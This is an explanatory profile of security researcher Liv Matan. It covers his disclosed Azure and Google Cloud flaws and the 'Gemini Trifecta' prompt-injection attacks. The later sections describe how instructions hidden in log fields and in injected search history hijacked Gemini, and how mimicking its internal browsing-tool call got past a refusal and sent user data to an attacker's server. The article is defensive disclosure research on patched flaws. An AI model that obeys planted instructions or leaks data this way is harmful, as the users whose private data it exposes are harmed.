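# Liv Matan: cloud vulnerability research and the Gemini Trifecta

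## Who is Liv Matan, and what does a cloud vulnerability researcher do?

Liv Matan is an Israeli security researcher who looks for flaws in cloud platforms, the computing services that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and others rent out over the internet. He worked at Ermetic, a cloud security company, and then at Tenable, a larger American security company that acquired Ermetic in 2023. Outside his field he is best known for the "Gemini Trifecta", three flaws in Google's AI assistant Gemini that exposed users' private data. Tenable's *The Trifecta* (2025) made them public on 30 September 2025, after Google had fixed them. Matan had already presented one of them in a talk that July.

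### Career

Matan served as a software developer in Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, and studied computer science at the Weizmann Institute of Science. Both facts come from *Liv Matan*, his profile page at Ermetic, and later speaker biographies repeat them. None of these pages gives dates for his service or studies, or names a degree.

Matan's earliest dated post on record, published by Ermetic on 19 January 2023, covers EmojiDeploy, a flaw in Microsoft's Azure cloud. On 1 February he wrote about how attackers could exploit the feature that gives programs running on other clouds access to Google Cloud. On 4 May he described three flaws in an Azure service for managing APIs, the interfaces through which programs call one another. SiliconANGLE's *Ermetic announces CNAPPgoat, a new open-source project for cloud security testing* (2023) described Ermetic that August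 as a cloud infrastructure security company.

Matan presumably joined Tenable when it acquired Ermetic in 2023. His own biographies list Ermetic before Tenable but don't give a date for the move. Lior Zatlavi, who worked with him at Ermetic, joined Tenable "along with the Ermetic acquisition in 2023", according to SANS's *Lior Zatlavi*.

Matan's job title has changed several times, though the changes are probably smaller than the wording suggests. At Ermetic he was a cloud security researcher. By mid-2024 he was a senior security researcher at Tenable, or "senior cloud security researcher" in one of the company's press releases. Black Hat, a large commercial security conference, billed him as "Vulnerability Researcher" for a webinar in July 2025 and, on the same page, as a senior security researcher. The most recent title on record is senior research engineer, which CIOL and SecurityBrief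 US both used when covering flaws that Tenable published in February 2026 in Looker, a Google data-analysis product. Both outlets appear to be quoting the same Tenable statement, so they count as one source for the title.

Alongside his salaried work, Matan has been a bug bounty hunter, someone who reports flaws to companies for a reward. In 2023 his biographies listed flaws he had found in Azure, Facebook and GitLab, a platform for storing and managing software code. BSides Las Vegas' *Liv Matan* (2024) adds Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services (AWS). The biographies do not separate what he found in his own time from what he found for an employer, and the two may overlap, since he found his best-known Azure flaw while working for Ermetic.

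Microsoft and Google have both recognised Matan for his reports. Black Hat's *Liv Matan* (2024) uses the phrase "Microsoft's Most Valuable Researcher", which refers to a leaderboard of outside researchers kept by the Microsoft Security Response Center, the team that handles reports of flaws in Microsoft's products. More than one researcher can hold the title, and fwd:cloudsec (2026), the speaker list of a cloud security conference, mentions it for someone at another company. Matan's biographies give neither his rank nor the year, but the title is missing from his 2023 biographies and present by June 2024, which suggests that he earned it in between. *Read Between The Logs* (2025), the programme entry for his July 2025 talk, places him among the top eight Google vulnerability researchers for 2024.

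Almost everything above comes from his employers or from conference pages, which normally print what the speaker sends in. The biographies share whole sentences, so their agreement adds little evidence. Nothing else supports the claims about his military service and studies. His technical work is better supported, because the vendors fixed the flaws and people outside Tenable have read the research. For example, the security newsletter tl;dr sec credited "Tenable's Liv Matan" with an "impressive find" in Gerrit, Google's code review tool. The flaw allowed unauthorised code submissions to at least 18 Google projects.

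### Tenants, service accounts and shared risk

A cloud provider runs many customers on the same equipment and software, so two rival banks may share both without knowing it. Each customer gets a tenant, an area that the provider's software is supposed to keep separate from all the others. A cross-tenant flaw lets one customer reach another's data. Tenable's *LeakyLooker* (2026), which covers nine such flaws in Google's reporting tool Looker Studio, describes tenants as "different companies".

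Programs inside a tenant need permissions, as employees do. A program that resizes photographs, for example, has to read the folder that stores them. Cloud platforms give programs their own identities, called service accounts (Azure's equivalent is the managed identity). A service account can be a better target for an attacker than a person's login, because nobody watches it being used and it often has more permissions than its task needs.

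Matan (2024) described an example in *One Click, Six Services*. When a Google Cloud customer creates a "cloud function", a small program that the platform runs on demand, one click creates resources in as many as six services. These include a storage area, a registry for software packages and Cloud Build, which turns source code into something that can run. Matan found that an attacker could exploit the trust between these services to run code as Cloud Build's default service account, and so gain high privileges over storage and the package registry. Gaining more permissions than one was granted is called privilege escalation. The customer had done nothing wrong and might not have known that Cloud Build existed.

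That layering is one reason a flaw in the provider's own service is worse than the same flaw in one customer's program. The other is scale. A malicious software package ordinarily harms the server that installs it. Matan (2025) pointed out in *The GCP Jenga Tower* that if the provider installs the package in one of its own services, it reaches a service deployed to millions. The flaw behind that talk, CloudImposer, allowed remote code execution (RCE), meaning an attacker could run their own programs on someone else's machine over a network.

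A remote code execution (RCE) flaw in Looker shows how the separation between cloud customers can fail. Tenable's *LookOut* (2026) explains that on the copies of Looker that Google hosts, an attacker who had taken over one server could have opened a folder of secrets, such as passwords and keys, that several customers' systems shared, and used them to reach other customers. When an organisation ran Looker on its own machines, the same flaw could have let an attacker move deeper into that organisation's network but not reach other organisations' data.

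Google patched its hosted version once, and customers using it didn't have to do anything to be protected, but organisations running their own copies stayed exposed until they installed the update.

### From a finding to a publication

Much of the daily work is checking whether a service enforces the limits its screens imply. In the Looker Studio research, the team intercepted the requests a browser sent to Google and altered them before they arrived. Although the menus offered only the user's own data sources, Google's servers accepted altered requests that named someone else's. Matan also wrote and released a tool that reveals the hidden calls a cloud provider makes when a customer clicks a button.

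Legitimate cloud vulnerability researchers avoid affecting real customers. To test Looker Studio, Tenable attacked a mock victim project that it had set up itself. In its Looker research, the team stopped once it had confirmed that it could extract data from an internal database.

The next step is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, the vendor fixes it, and the researcher publishes after the fix or on an agreed date. The delay keeps criminals from learning about the attack while it still works. Publication lets customers check whether they need to act, and lets other engineers avoid the same mistake. Tenable also issues an advisory for each flaw, a short formal notice numbered TRA-year-number. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cross-Tenant SQL Injection Vulnerability on Big Query*, for example, rates a Looker Studio flaw "High" and summarises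 the attack in a few lines. The nine Looker Studio advisories all carry 2025 numbers, while the full account appeared on 10 March 2026, so the process can take months.

Many vendors pay for reports of security flaws. These payments, called bug bounties, are a cheap way for vendors to learn of flaws before attackers use them. Both sets of Looker findings went through Google's bug bounty program, the Cloud Vulnerability Reward Program. Tenable thanked the program's staff for their "support, collaboration, and professionalism" but did not mention a sum.

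Tenable's job adverts give reasons other than bounties for employing researchers to examine other companies' products. *Staff Vulnerability Researcher* asks for someone to find previously unknown flaws in major cloud providers and AI platforms, and to present the work at conferences and in papers and blogs, so publicity is part of the job. A second advert, also titled *Staff Vulnerability Researcher*, links the job to revenue, because the researcher develops checks that Tenable's own products use to detect flaws.

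Tenable promotes its products alongside its research. Tenable (2024) ended its press release about three of Matan's talks by directing readers to its cloud security product. The company also sells protection for AI assistants, so it gains when people worry about them. Tenable (2026) announced in August that its AI Exposure product now covered Google Gemini as well as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise and Microsoft Copilot.

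The findings are credible despite the commercial interest, because Google patched the flaws and the write-ups are detailed enough for other specialists to judge the method. The commercial interest is more likely to affect claims about how severe a flaw was, how many companies it could have affected, and how likely anyone was to exploit it. Those claims need independent evidence.

### Talks

Matan has presented most of his main findings in talks, usually within a year or so of the original work. The table lists the talks with known dates.

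| Date | Event | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | fwd:cloudsec, with Lior Zatlavi | The instance metadata service |
| 17 June 2024 | Conference session, Breakout 2 room | "One Click, Six Services": hidden steps in deploying a Google cloud function |
| 6 August 2024 | BSides Las Vegas, Tuscany Suites & Casino | FlowFixation and the risks of sharing a web domain |
| 7 August 2024 | Black Hat USA, Mandalay Bay, Las Vegas | "The GCP Jenga Tower": CloudImposer |
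| 10 August 2024 | DEF CON 32 Cloud Village, Las Vegas Convention Center | "One Click, Six Services" again |
| 1 July 2025 | Conference session, Crestone room | "Read Between The Logs": a flaw in Gemini Cloud Assist |
| 7 July 2025 | Black Hat webinar | "The GCP Jenga Tower" again |

The 2023 talk was about the instance metadata service, which provides credentials to programs running on a rented machine so that nobody has to store a password there. An attacker who can trick a program on that machine into requesting the credentials may be able to steal them. According to fwd:cloudsec's *Liv Matan* (2023), the two speakers compared how different providers protected the service. They used a real flaw in a leading provider to show that these protections can determine whether a vulnerability is critical.

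FlowFixation, the subject of the BSides talk, was a flaw in Managed Workflows for Apache Airflow, an AWS product that runs scheduled data-processing jobs. The flaw arose because cloud providers often give every customer a web address under the same parent domain, and browsers tend to treat such addresses as parts of one site. An attacker could open an account, get an address under the same domain as the victim's and use it to hijack the victim's session, possibly going on to run code on the underlying machines. Matan recommended the public suffix list, which browsers can use to identify parent domains that have unrelated owners beneath them. He said that listing the domains there could have prevented several serious cloud flaws, including ones that other people had found.

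His biographies also list the conferences SecTor and INTENT, without dates or talk titles. They already included the DEF CON Cloud Village by June 2024, so he had apparently spoken there before August of that year. No 2026 talk of his is on record. The fwd:cloudsec speaker list for that year includes two of his Tenable colleagues, Clément Notin and Ron Popov, speaking about the identities of AI agents, but not Matan.

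### Prompt injection

With the July 2025 talk on Gemini Cloud Assist, Google's AI helper for people who run cloud systems, Matan moved from flaws in ordinary software to a weakness of language models called prompt injection. In prompt injection, an attacker writes text that a language model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. This works because the model receives the user's request and everything else it reads as one stretch of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and other content.

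Sometimes an attacker gets text into the user's own message, for instance by persuading the user to paste it in. In indirect prompt injection, the text instead reaches the model through material that it reads. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page about gardening, not knowing that the page's owner has added a line in white letters on a white background. The line asks any AI that reads the page to finish with a compliment to tulips. The summary then ends with praise for tulips that the user never asked for and can't trace. This is harmless, but an assistant that can also open the user's email or follow links could obey a harmful request in the same way.

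The carrier does not have to be a web page. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2025, other researchers presented an attack on Gemini that used a Google Calendar invitation. They noted in the abstract of *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) that people had often dismissed such attacks as "impractical and exotic" because they presumed that writing them took expertise in attacking machine-learning systems. Matan's carrier was a log, the running record that a computer system keeps of its own activity. In *Read Between The Logs*, he described how the attacker plants the text in the victim's logs and waits for a defender to ask Gemini what the logs mean.

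## What did Matan find in Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud?

Before he worked on Gemini, Matan found flaws in cloud software that didn't use a language model. In most of them, a program that already had high permissions acted on a request or ran code without properly checking where it came from, so the attacker didn't need to steal anyone's password.

### EmojiDeploy

Anyone who runs a website or small program on Azure gets a management panel built on an open-source tool called Kudu. Developers can use the panel to install new versions of their program. Tenable's *EmojiDeploy* says that Azure turns the panel on by default, and that most customers seemed unfamiliar with it or unaware of it. SC Media's *Cross-site forgery bug would facilitate remote code execution in Microsoft Azure services* credits Matan with discovering a flaw in the panel.

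The attack used cross-site request forgery, which relies on the way browsers keep people logged in. When someone logs in to a site, the site stores a small piece of data called a cookie in their browser, and the browser sends it back with every later request so that they don't have to log in again. If a malicious page makes the browser send a request to that site, the browser may include the cookie. The site then receives what looks like a normal request from the logged-in user, who doesn't know it was sent.

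Kudu's defences against this attack all had gaps. Browsers offer a cookie setting that stops other sites from using a login in this way, but Kudu's cookies had it turned off. Kudu's server also checked the web address each request came from, and this check took Matan longer to beat. The server accepted addresses with certain odd punctuation marks, but modern browsers won't open such addresses. Browsers do allow hyphens and underscores, but the server rejected both. Matan eventually found a combination of dots and an underscore that both the server and browsers would accept. It looked like a small face, which gave the flaw its name.

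Matan then needed a useful request to forge, and Kudu had one that installs a program from a zip file. The panel normally sent that request with extra HTTP headers that browsers don't let outside pages add freely. The server could have blocked the forgery by checking for those headers, but it didn't.

An attacker would send a link to a malicious page to someone who managed an Azure program and was logged in to their Microsoft account. Opening the link made the victim's browser send Kudu a zip file of the attacker's code, which Kudu installed. The attacker could then run commands, read or delete the program's data and take over its managed identity. Depending on that identity's permissions, the damage could be limited to a single web page or extend to most of the company's Azure account.

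Ermetic reported the flaw on 26 October 2022. Microsoft classed it as remote code execution and awarded a $30,000 bounty eight days later. On 6 December, Microsoft released a global fix with a stricter address check and a safer cookie setting. Ermetic published the research about six weeks later. Tenable mentions no real attacks that used the flaw.

Matan also described three flaws in Azure's API Management service that May. Two let an attacker make Azure's servers send requests to addresses the attacker chose, and the third let someone upload a file outside the intended folder.

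### CloudImposer

Most programs depend on packages, pieces of ready-made code that an installer downloads from a registry. Anyone can upload a package to PyPI, the public registry for the programming language Python. Companies often also keep a private registry for code they don't want to share.

In a dependency confusion attack, an installer fetches an attacker's public package instead of a private package with the same name. Suppose a bank keeps version 1 of a package called "ledger-tools" in its private registry, and the public registry PyPI has no package of that name. An attacker uploads a malicious "ledger-tools" to PyPI and labels it version 99. If the bank's installer searches both registries and picks the higher version, it installs the attacker's code. The security researcher Alex Birsan first documented this attack in February 2021, according to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes GCP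 Composer Flaw* (2024).

Tenable noticed that Google's documentation encouraged this mistake. For three services, it recommended installing private packages with an option that makes the installer search PyPI as well as the private registry. The researchers then found that Google had used this option itself in Cloud Composer, a service that runs scheduled data-processing jobs. Google installed one of its private packages on every copy of Composer, and nobody had registered that package's name on PyPI.

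As a precaution, Google had asked for exactly version 0.1.0, so a package labelled version 99 would not have worked. But Tenable found that when both registries had a package with the same name and version, the installer took the one from PyPI. The installer's maintainers had known about the risk for years. The Hacker News quotes one who said in 2018 that treating two such packages as interchangeable was a deliberate feature and unlikely to change.

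Tenable tested the attack by uploading a package to PyPI under the unclaimed name. SecurityWeek reported in *Dependency Confusion Could Have Led to RCE in Google Cloud Platform* that the package ran on Google's internal servers. Matan described receiving hundreds of DNS requests (lookups of internet addresses) from those servers until a PyPI safeguard stopped the test. An attacker could have stolen service account credentials and used them to reach other Google Cloud services.

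Tenable titled its post of 16 September 2024 "Executing Code on Millions of Google Servers with a Single Malicious Package". The wording in the press release was more cautious, "potentially millions", according to TechRadar's *Researchers uncover RCE exploit in Google Cloud, millions of servers at risk*. Tenable did show that its code ran inside Google, but the hundreds of DNS requests don't establish how many servers ran it, since one machine can send many requests. The figure of millions is an inference based on Google putting the package on every copy of Composer. A malicious version would have reached all of them if it had got through Google's release process.

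Google told Tenable that the test code would probably not have run in customers' environments, because it would have failed integration tests, which check that new software works with the rest of a system. Dark Reading's *'CloudImposer' Flaw in Google Cloud Affected Millions of Servers* includes this statement, but its headline goes further than the evidence. Google has reasons to play the flaw down, and a patient attacker might have written a package that passed the tests, but nobody has demonstrated that. Google and Tenable agree that an outsider's code ran on Google's internal servers, which was serious in itself.

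There is fairly good evidence that criminals didn't exploit the flaw before Matan found it. Google compared the package's checksum, a kind of digital fingerprint, in each released version of the software and found no sign of exploitation. A swapped package would have had a different checksum.

Google took about three months to fix the flaw, according to the timeline in Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in GCP Composer* (2024), although SecurityWeek wrote that Google patched it immediately. Tenable reported the flaw on 18 January 2024, and a week later Google answered that the flaw didn't meet its severity standards. Tenable disputed this. Google reviewed the report again and awarded a bounty on 26 March. The advisory, which credits Matan and rates the flaw "Critical", gives 22 April as the date of the fix, while press reports say May.

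Google now installs the package only from its private registry and verifies the checksum. Its documentation now recommends an option that searches only the registry the customer names. Customers who need several registries can use a Google service that controls the order in which the installer searches them. Customers who had already followed the old advice had to check their own installation commands. Tenable assumed there were many of them but gave no count. The installer itself still allowed the attack in 2024. The Python Software Foundation told Tenable that someone had submitted a proposal in February 2023 to reduce the risk, but that no implementation had been accepted or completed.

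### ConfusedFunction, ImageRunner and ConfusedComposer

Matan found three cases of the "confused deputy" problem in Google Cloud. In a cloud, service accounts carry out many of the actions that users start. This is safe only if the service checks that the user has the right to request the action. Security engineers call a program that skips this check a confused deputy because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

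The ConfusedFunction flaw, which Matan presented in "One Click, Six Services", let someone with permission only to create or update cloud functions act as Cloud Build's default service account. Developers list the packages a function needs, and Cloud Build installs them. An attacker could list a malicious package containing a script that runs during installation. Running inside Cloud Build, the script could request the account's credentials and send them to the attacker. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability In Cloud Functions* notes that this account could read, among other things, the source code of the project's other functions.

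ConfusedComposer worked the same way in another service, Cloud Composer, which lets users add their own Python packages. Composer had Cloud Build install them using the same powerful default account, so an attacker who could edit a Composer environment could get that account's credentials too. Tenable's *ConfusedComposer* (2025) says that full control of the victim's project was "well within reach" with those credentials.

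ImageRunner was a vulnerability in Cloud Run, another Google service, which runs programs from container images, files that package a program with everything it needs. When a user updated a program on Cloud Run, they named the image to use, and a Google-managed service account fetched it. Tenable's *ImageRunner* (2025) explains that Google didn't check whether the user had permission to read that image. An attacker who could update a program could name any private image in the same project, add a command to run when it started, and search the image for passwords or proprietary code. Tenable suspected that the service account could also reach Google's own internal images, but didn't test this for security reasons.

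Bushell-Embling (2025) attributes the ImageRunner findings to Matan in *Tenable reveals GCP vulnerability*. Tenable credits him with the other two in its advisories, including *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in GCP Composer* (2025).

| Flaw | Reported to Google | Fix | Source crediting Matan |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConfusedFunction | 13 July 2023 | Partial, mid-2024; older accounts unchanged | Tenable |
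| ImageRunner | 19 October 2024 | 28 January 2025 | Bushell-Embling |
| ConfusedComposer | 19 October 2024 | New environments by 30 January 2025; existing ones due in April 2025 | Tenable |

Tenable rated ConfusedFunction, ImageRunner and ConfusedComposer "Medium", presumably because the attacker first needs an account with some permissions in the victim's project. None of them lets one customer attack another. They matter most after a break-in, when an intruder with a junior employee's login wants more access. Tenable doesn't mention any real attacks that used them in its write-ups.

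Google paid a bounty for ConfusedFunction and acknowledged it as a "bypass of significant security controls". Yet its fix for that flaw is the least complete. Customers can now choose a less powerful account for the installation step, and Google changed the default for new projects. It left existing projects unchanged to avoid breaking programs that relied on the old behaviour. Tenable's *ConfusedFunction* (2024) therefore advised customers to replace the old account themselves in every function that used it. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research group, later repeated the experiment and found the technique for stealing the credentials no longer worked. It presumably tested a new project, so its result doesn't contradict Tenable's warning about old ones.

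Google first responded to the ImageRunner report by saying that Cloud Run was "working as intended", according to the timeline in Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in GCP Cloud Run* (2025). Less than two weeks later, Google was working on a fix. Cloud Run now checks that whoever updates a program has permission to read the image. The change could break some customers' existing set-ups, so Google warned them in November 2024, two months before it finished the rollout.

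### The Jenga argument

Matan compares these flaws to the game Jenga, in which players pull blocks from a wooden tower until it falls. Cloud providers build new services on top of older ones, often without showing customers the lower layers. "If one layer has risky default settings, then that risk can spread to others," he said in KBI.Media's *Tenable Research Exposes ConfusedComposer, A Privilege Escalation Vulnerability in Google Cloud Platform*. His Black Hat talk, which combined CloudImposer with the ConfusedFunction research, had the same theme.

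ConfusedComposer is the best evidence for the argument. Cloud Build's default account had too many permissions, which caused a flaw first in Cloud Functions and then in Composer, both of which Google had built on Cloud Build. Google's fix for Cloud Functions did not protect Composer, and Tenable reported the Composer flaw four months after Google had begun offering that fix.

Tenable presents ImageRunner as another example, but it fits the pattern less well. The service account that fetched the images needed its permissions to do its job. Google fixed the flaw by adding a missing check on the user, without separating the services. Building services on top of each other is therefore not necessarily unsafe, but each new layer is another place where someone can forget such a check.

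Tenable also says the problem exists at all the major cloud providers, though Matan's published examples come mostly from Google. Cisco Talos extended the ConfusedFunction idea to the equivalent services at Amazon and Microsoft by creating functions that installed a malicious package. This shows that attackers can use the installation step to run code on other clouds, but it doesn't prove that those clouds have the same overpowered default account.

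Tenable Research has since found more flaws of this kind at Google. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Cloud Monitoring PE to Cloud Run* describes how a user with few permissions could get Google's monitoring service to call programs that the user had no right to call. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Eventarc PE to Service Agent with Pipelines*, also from Tenable, describes how a user with limited permissions could exploit a flaw in Eventarc, which passes messages between services, to obtain credentials for any service account in the project.

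Tenable points out that when Google creates resources inside a customer's account, the customer is responsible for securing them, even if they never asked for them. This is a good reason to show customers which resources a click creates, as Matan's free tool does.

### LeakyLooker

The Looker Studio flaws were more serious in that they were cross-tenant. A shared report can fetch its data with the permissions of its owner or its viewer, and attackers could exploit either arrangement, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover ‘LeakyLooker’ Vulnerabilities in Google Looker Studio*. If the report used the owner's permissions, the attacker could run commands on the owner's data without the owner doing anything. If it used the viewer's, the attacker had to get a victim to open a malicious report or link.

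The flaw in copied reports is the easiest to understand. Suppose a charity uses Looker Studio to publish a chart of its monthly donations, drawn from a database that also contains the donors' names and addresses. An employee entered the database password when setting up the chart, and Looker Studio stored it. The public can view the chart but can't change it or see anything else in the database.

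A visitor could, however, copy the report. The visitor owned the copy and could edit it, but it still used the charity's stored password. Because Looker Studio lets people who edit a report write their own database commands, the visitor could retrieve or delete the donors' addresses without seeing the password. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Zero-Click Cross-Tenant SQL Injection Vulnerability Through Stored Credentials* (2025) describes the attack as a handful of clicks and one malicious command, and rates it "Critical".

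Other flaws in the set took more work. In one, an attacker shared a specially built report with a victim, whose browser then ran commands on the victim's own data. The commands left traces in the logs of a project the attacker controlled, from which the attacker could piece the database together. Another flaw let an attacker run up the victim's bill for BigQuery, Google's service for analysing large amounts of data.

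Matan said that the flaws potentially affected "any organization using" Google Sheets, BigQuery or almost any other data source that Looker Studio can connect to. That is an upper limit, because the attacks only worked under certain conditions. The copying attack, for example, required a report that was public or shared with the attacker, and that used a database with a stored password. The damage also depended on what that password allowed. If a charity had given its chart a read-only login, an attacker could have read its donor records but not changed or deleted them.

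Tenable reported the copying flaw to Google on 3 June 2025, along with a flaw in BigQuery. *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Zero-Click Cross-Tenant SQL Injection Vulnerability on Big Query* (2025), published by Tenable, credits the BigQuery flaw to Matan. Google awarded bounties for both. In July, Google asked for more time because it had received so many reports. Tenable insisted on the usual 90 days for the critical flaws and offered extensions of two weeks at a time for the rest. Google had fixed both flaws by August, and the BigQuery advisory appeared on 3 September. The news coverage of LeakyLooker in March 2026 was therefore partly about flaws that had been public for half a year.

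The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the nine flaws. This is weaker reassurance than the checksum comparison for CloudImposer, because the report doesn't describe what anyone checked. Google runs Looker Studio entirely on its own servers, so its fixes reached every customer at once.

LookOut is Tenable's name for two flaws it found in Looker, a separate product from Looker Studio. DQ Channels says Matan led the research, and Tenable credits his colleague Moshe Bernstein with a "pivotal role" in it.

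## How did Matan come to study Gemini, and how did the three attacks work?

The first Gemini flaw Matan found was in Gemini Cloud Assist, the AI helper inside Google Cloud. Tenable reported it on 19 December 2024, two months after it reported ImageRunner and ConfusedComposer. Tenable reported the two flaws in the Gemini assistant that the general public uses on 4 and 16 April 2025.

### From cloud services to Gemini

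In his abstract for *Read Between The Logs*, Matan doesn't explain why he turned to AI, and Tenable gives only a short account of how the work began. While evaluating Cloud Assist's log summaries, the researchers noticed that Gemini was reading the raw logs and not just basic details about them. They wondered what would happen if an attacker had written some of that text. Matan most likely turned to AI because Google added it to products he was already testing. But Tenable's work on ChatGPT's search feature also dates from that December, so Google Cloud may not have been the only thing that led him to AI.

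Money may have been part of Matan's motivation, though he had been reporting cloud flaws to Google since 2023, before it opened a separate bug bounty program for its cloud products in October 2024. The following March, Google (2025) reported that it had paid over $500,000 through the program for more than 200 flaws.

Matan's cloud research methods also worked on Gemini. Like several of the Google Cloud services he had tested, Gemini can be a confused deputy, because it has access to a user's data and may follow instructions that someone else wrote. Matan had also warned in his cloud talks about "treating cloud services like a black box", and the third Gemini attack depended on finding a hidden call of the kind his free tool reveals. He continued his cloud research too, and Tenable reported his BigQuery flaw in June 2025, after it had reported all three Gemini flaws.

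### Ways in and ways out

To steal data through an AI assistant, an attacker must get instructions into it and get the data out. Prompt injection gets the instructions in. Without a way to get the data out, the assistant might display the victim's private information on the victim's own screen, but the attacker would never see it.

By early 2025 Google had blocked the best-known ways to get a user's data out, which used images and links. When an assistant includes an image in its reply, the browser fetches the image from a web address. An attacker could tell the assistant to use an address on the attacker's server and add the user's home town to the end of it. The browser would then send the home town to the attacker when it tried to load the image. A link can carry data the same way, but the user has to click it.

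Tenable found that Gemini no longer displayed such images and sent links through a google.com address. Gemini also cut off some suspicious replies and sometimes refused to answer. In June 2025, Google (2025) described further layers of defence, including models that look for malicious instructions in emails and files, and reminders to Gemini to stick to the user's task. Gemini could also ask the user to confirm risky actions, such as deleting a calendar event.

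Tenable hypothesized that data could still leave through one of Gemini's tools. Filtering the reply wouldn't help if Gemini contacted the attacker's server while preparing the reply. The researchers then found two new ways in, through logs and search history, and one new way out, through the tool Gemini uses to read web pages.

The log and search attacks didn't need the new method of sending data out, though. In Tenable's demonstrations, both ended with an ordinary link in Gemini's reply, so Google's restrictions on links evidently had gaps.

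### Cloud Assist: instructions in a log

Suppose a shop runs its website on Google Cloud. Each visit leaves an entry in the shop's logs, including a field called User-Agent, which normally contains the name and version of the visitor's browser. Visitors can put any text in that field without logging in.

In Tenable's attack, the field contained instructions for Gemini. The researchers added punctuation that made the field appear to end early, so that Gemini would read the rest as instructions and not as part of the log entry. The text stayed in the log until someone at the shop used Gemini to look at it. That person might press a button labelled "Explain this log entry" or ask why the website was failing for some customers, which also made Gemini search the logs.

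The researchers tested this on a mock victim's cloud function. Gemini included the attacker's message and link in its summary. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini AI Hacks Involving Poisoned Logs, Search Results*, the link led to a Google phishing page, and in Tenable's video of the test, the attacker obtains the victim's login details.

The victim had to ask about the logs, click the link and enter a password. Asking about logs is routine for people who run cloud systems. Clicking the link and entering a password are the mistakes that any phishing attack relies on, but people are probably more likely to trust a link in a summary from Google's tool than one in a stranger's email. The attacker's instructions were also hard to spot, because Cloud Assist showed them only if the user opened a section called "Additional prompt details".

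Tenable also proposed a more damaging version, in which the planted text could tell Gemini to list the company's publicly reachable systems, or mistakes in its permission settings, and put the results into a link. In The Hacker News' *Google Gemini AI Flaws* (2025), Matan says this "should be possible" because Gemini had permission to look up that information. Tenable doesn't describe testing it, and the victim would presumably still have had to click the link.

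Some press coverage missed this distinction. SiliconANGLE's *‘Gemini Trifecta’ vulnerabilities in Google AI highlight risks of indirect prompt injection* (2025) lists phishing links and queries about cloud systems side by side, as if Tenable had shown both. The Hacker News lists the Cloud Asset API among the places where an attacker could plant text, but Tenable had listed it as something Gemini could call on the attacker's behalf.

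Tenable lists ten kinds of Google Cloud service that an attacker could have used to plant text in logs. It also suggested that, because planting the text required no account, an attacker could have sent the same text to many companies and waited for someone to ask Gemini about it. This would have worked only on companies whose staff used Cloud Assist to read their logs.

Google fixed the flaw in 76 days, according to the timeline in Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, which credits Matan. Log summaries now show full web addresses as plain text instead of clickable links. That blocks the phishing link and makes the proposed theft much harder, but it doesn't stop Gemini from following instructions in a log. The Hacker News mentions additional protections against prompt injection without describing them.

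Matan also looked at Azure Copilot, Microsoft's equivalent of Cloud Assist, and wrote in *Read Between The Logs* that it "does not yet seem to be mature enough to be susceptible". In other words, it seems to have been safe from this attack because it could do less, which might change as Microsoft improves it.

### Search Personalization: searches the user never made

Gemini's Search Personalization feature used people's past Google searches to tailor its replies. Someone who had often searched for vegan recipes, for example, might get vegan suggestions when asking for restaurant recommendations. Matan found that a malicious web page could add searches to a visitor's history, and that Gemini would follow instructions written in those searches.

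When the victim opened the page, a script began redirecting the browser to a Google search that the attacker had written. It waited long enough for Google to record the search, then cancelled the redirect, so the victim stayed on the same page. The script could repeat this with other searches. As in EmojiDeploy, the victim's browser sent a request that the victim hadn't chosen to make, but here the attack took effect only when Gemini later read the search history.

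Gemini didn't process searches that were too long or contained certain characters, so the researchers spread the instructions over several searches. An active user's history might also contain so many real searches that Gemini would miss the planted ones. Flooding the history with planted searches made the attack much more reliable.

In the demonstration, the planted searches contained instructions for Gemini to answer a simple greeting with a link. The link's address contained the user's saved information, the facts Gemini stores about someone for later conversations. When the mock victim greeted Gemini, the link appeared, and clicking it would send the information to the attacker's server. Tenable's *Gemini Search Personalization Model*, the advisory that credits Matan with finding the flaw, lists the user's name, location and past activities among the data at risk.

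Tenable wrote that its two new ways in needed "almost no social engineering", meaning that the attacker hardly had to trick anyone. That is reasonable for planting the searches, since people often open unfamiliar web pages, but less convincing for the whole theft. The victim had to open the page, later use Gemini's personalised search, type the greeting and click an unexplained link. A real attacker could probably have disguised the link better, but would still have needed the victim to click it.

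Google paid a bounty within six days of the report and then took months to deal with the flaw. Tenable repeatedly asked for updates from April to June. On 1 July, shortly before the advisory was due, Google asked for a 48-hour delay. It was still working on the problem on 10 July, the new date Tenable had set, and the next day it asked for two more weeks. Tenable agreed and published the advisory on 25 July, 112 days after its report.

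Tenable doesn't give the exact date of the fix. Google "rolled back the vulnerable model", presumably to an earlier version, and continued to strengthen the related features. According to Tenable, the underlying problem was that Gemini couldn't tell a user's own searches from planted ones. Withdrawing the model protected users from the attack, but Google may not have solved that problem.

### The Browsing Tool: data in a web address

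The third flaw was the new way to get data out of Gemini. Gemini's Browsing Tool fetches web pages so that Gemini can summarise them. To fetch a page, it has to send the page's address to the server that hosts it, and an address can include extra information. For example, when someone searches a shop's website for "red shoes", those words often appear at the end of the address. If Gemini put a user's saved information in the address, the server's owner would receive it whatever the page contained.

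The researchers first told Gemini in plain words to send the saved information to an outside website. Gemini treated the request as suspicious and didn't comply. They then used "Show thinking", a feature that displays some of the steps Gemini takes before it replies. This showed them the form of the internal call Gemini makes to open a web page.

The next prompt imitated that call. The researchers put a placeholder where the saved information would go and told Gemini to look up the information first, a step they found crucial. Gemini filled in the placeholder and sent the request. The researchers' server received it, with the mock victim's data in the address.

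The browsing tool sent the request without a click or a confirmation message. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* notes that the tool didn't sufficiently check where it was sending a request or why. Google's defences against images and links didn't stop the attack, because the data didn't have to appear in Gemini's reply.

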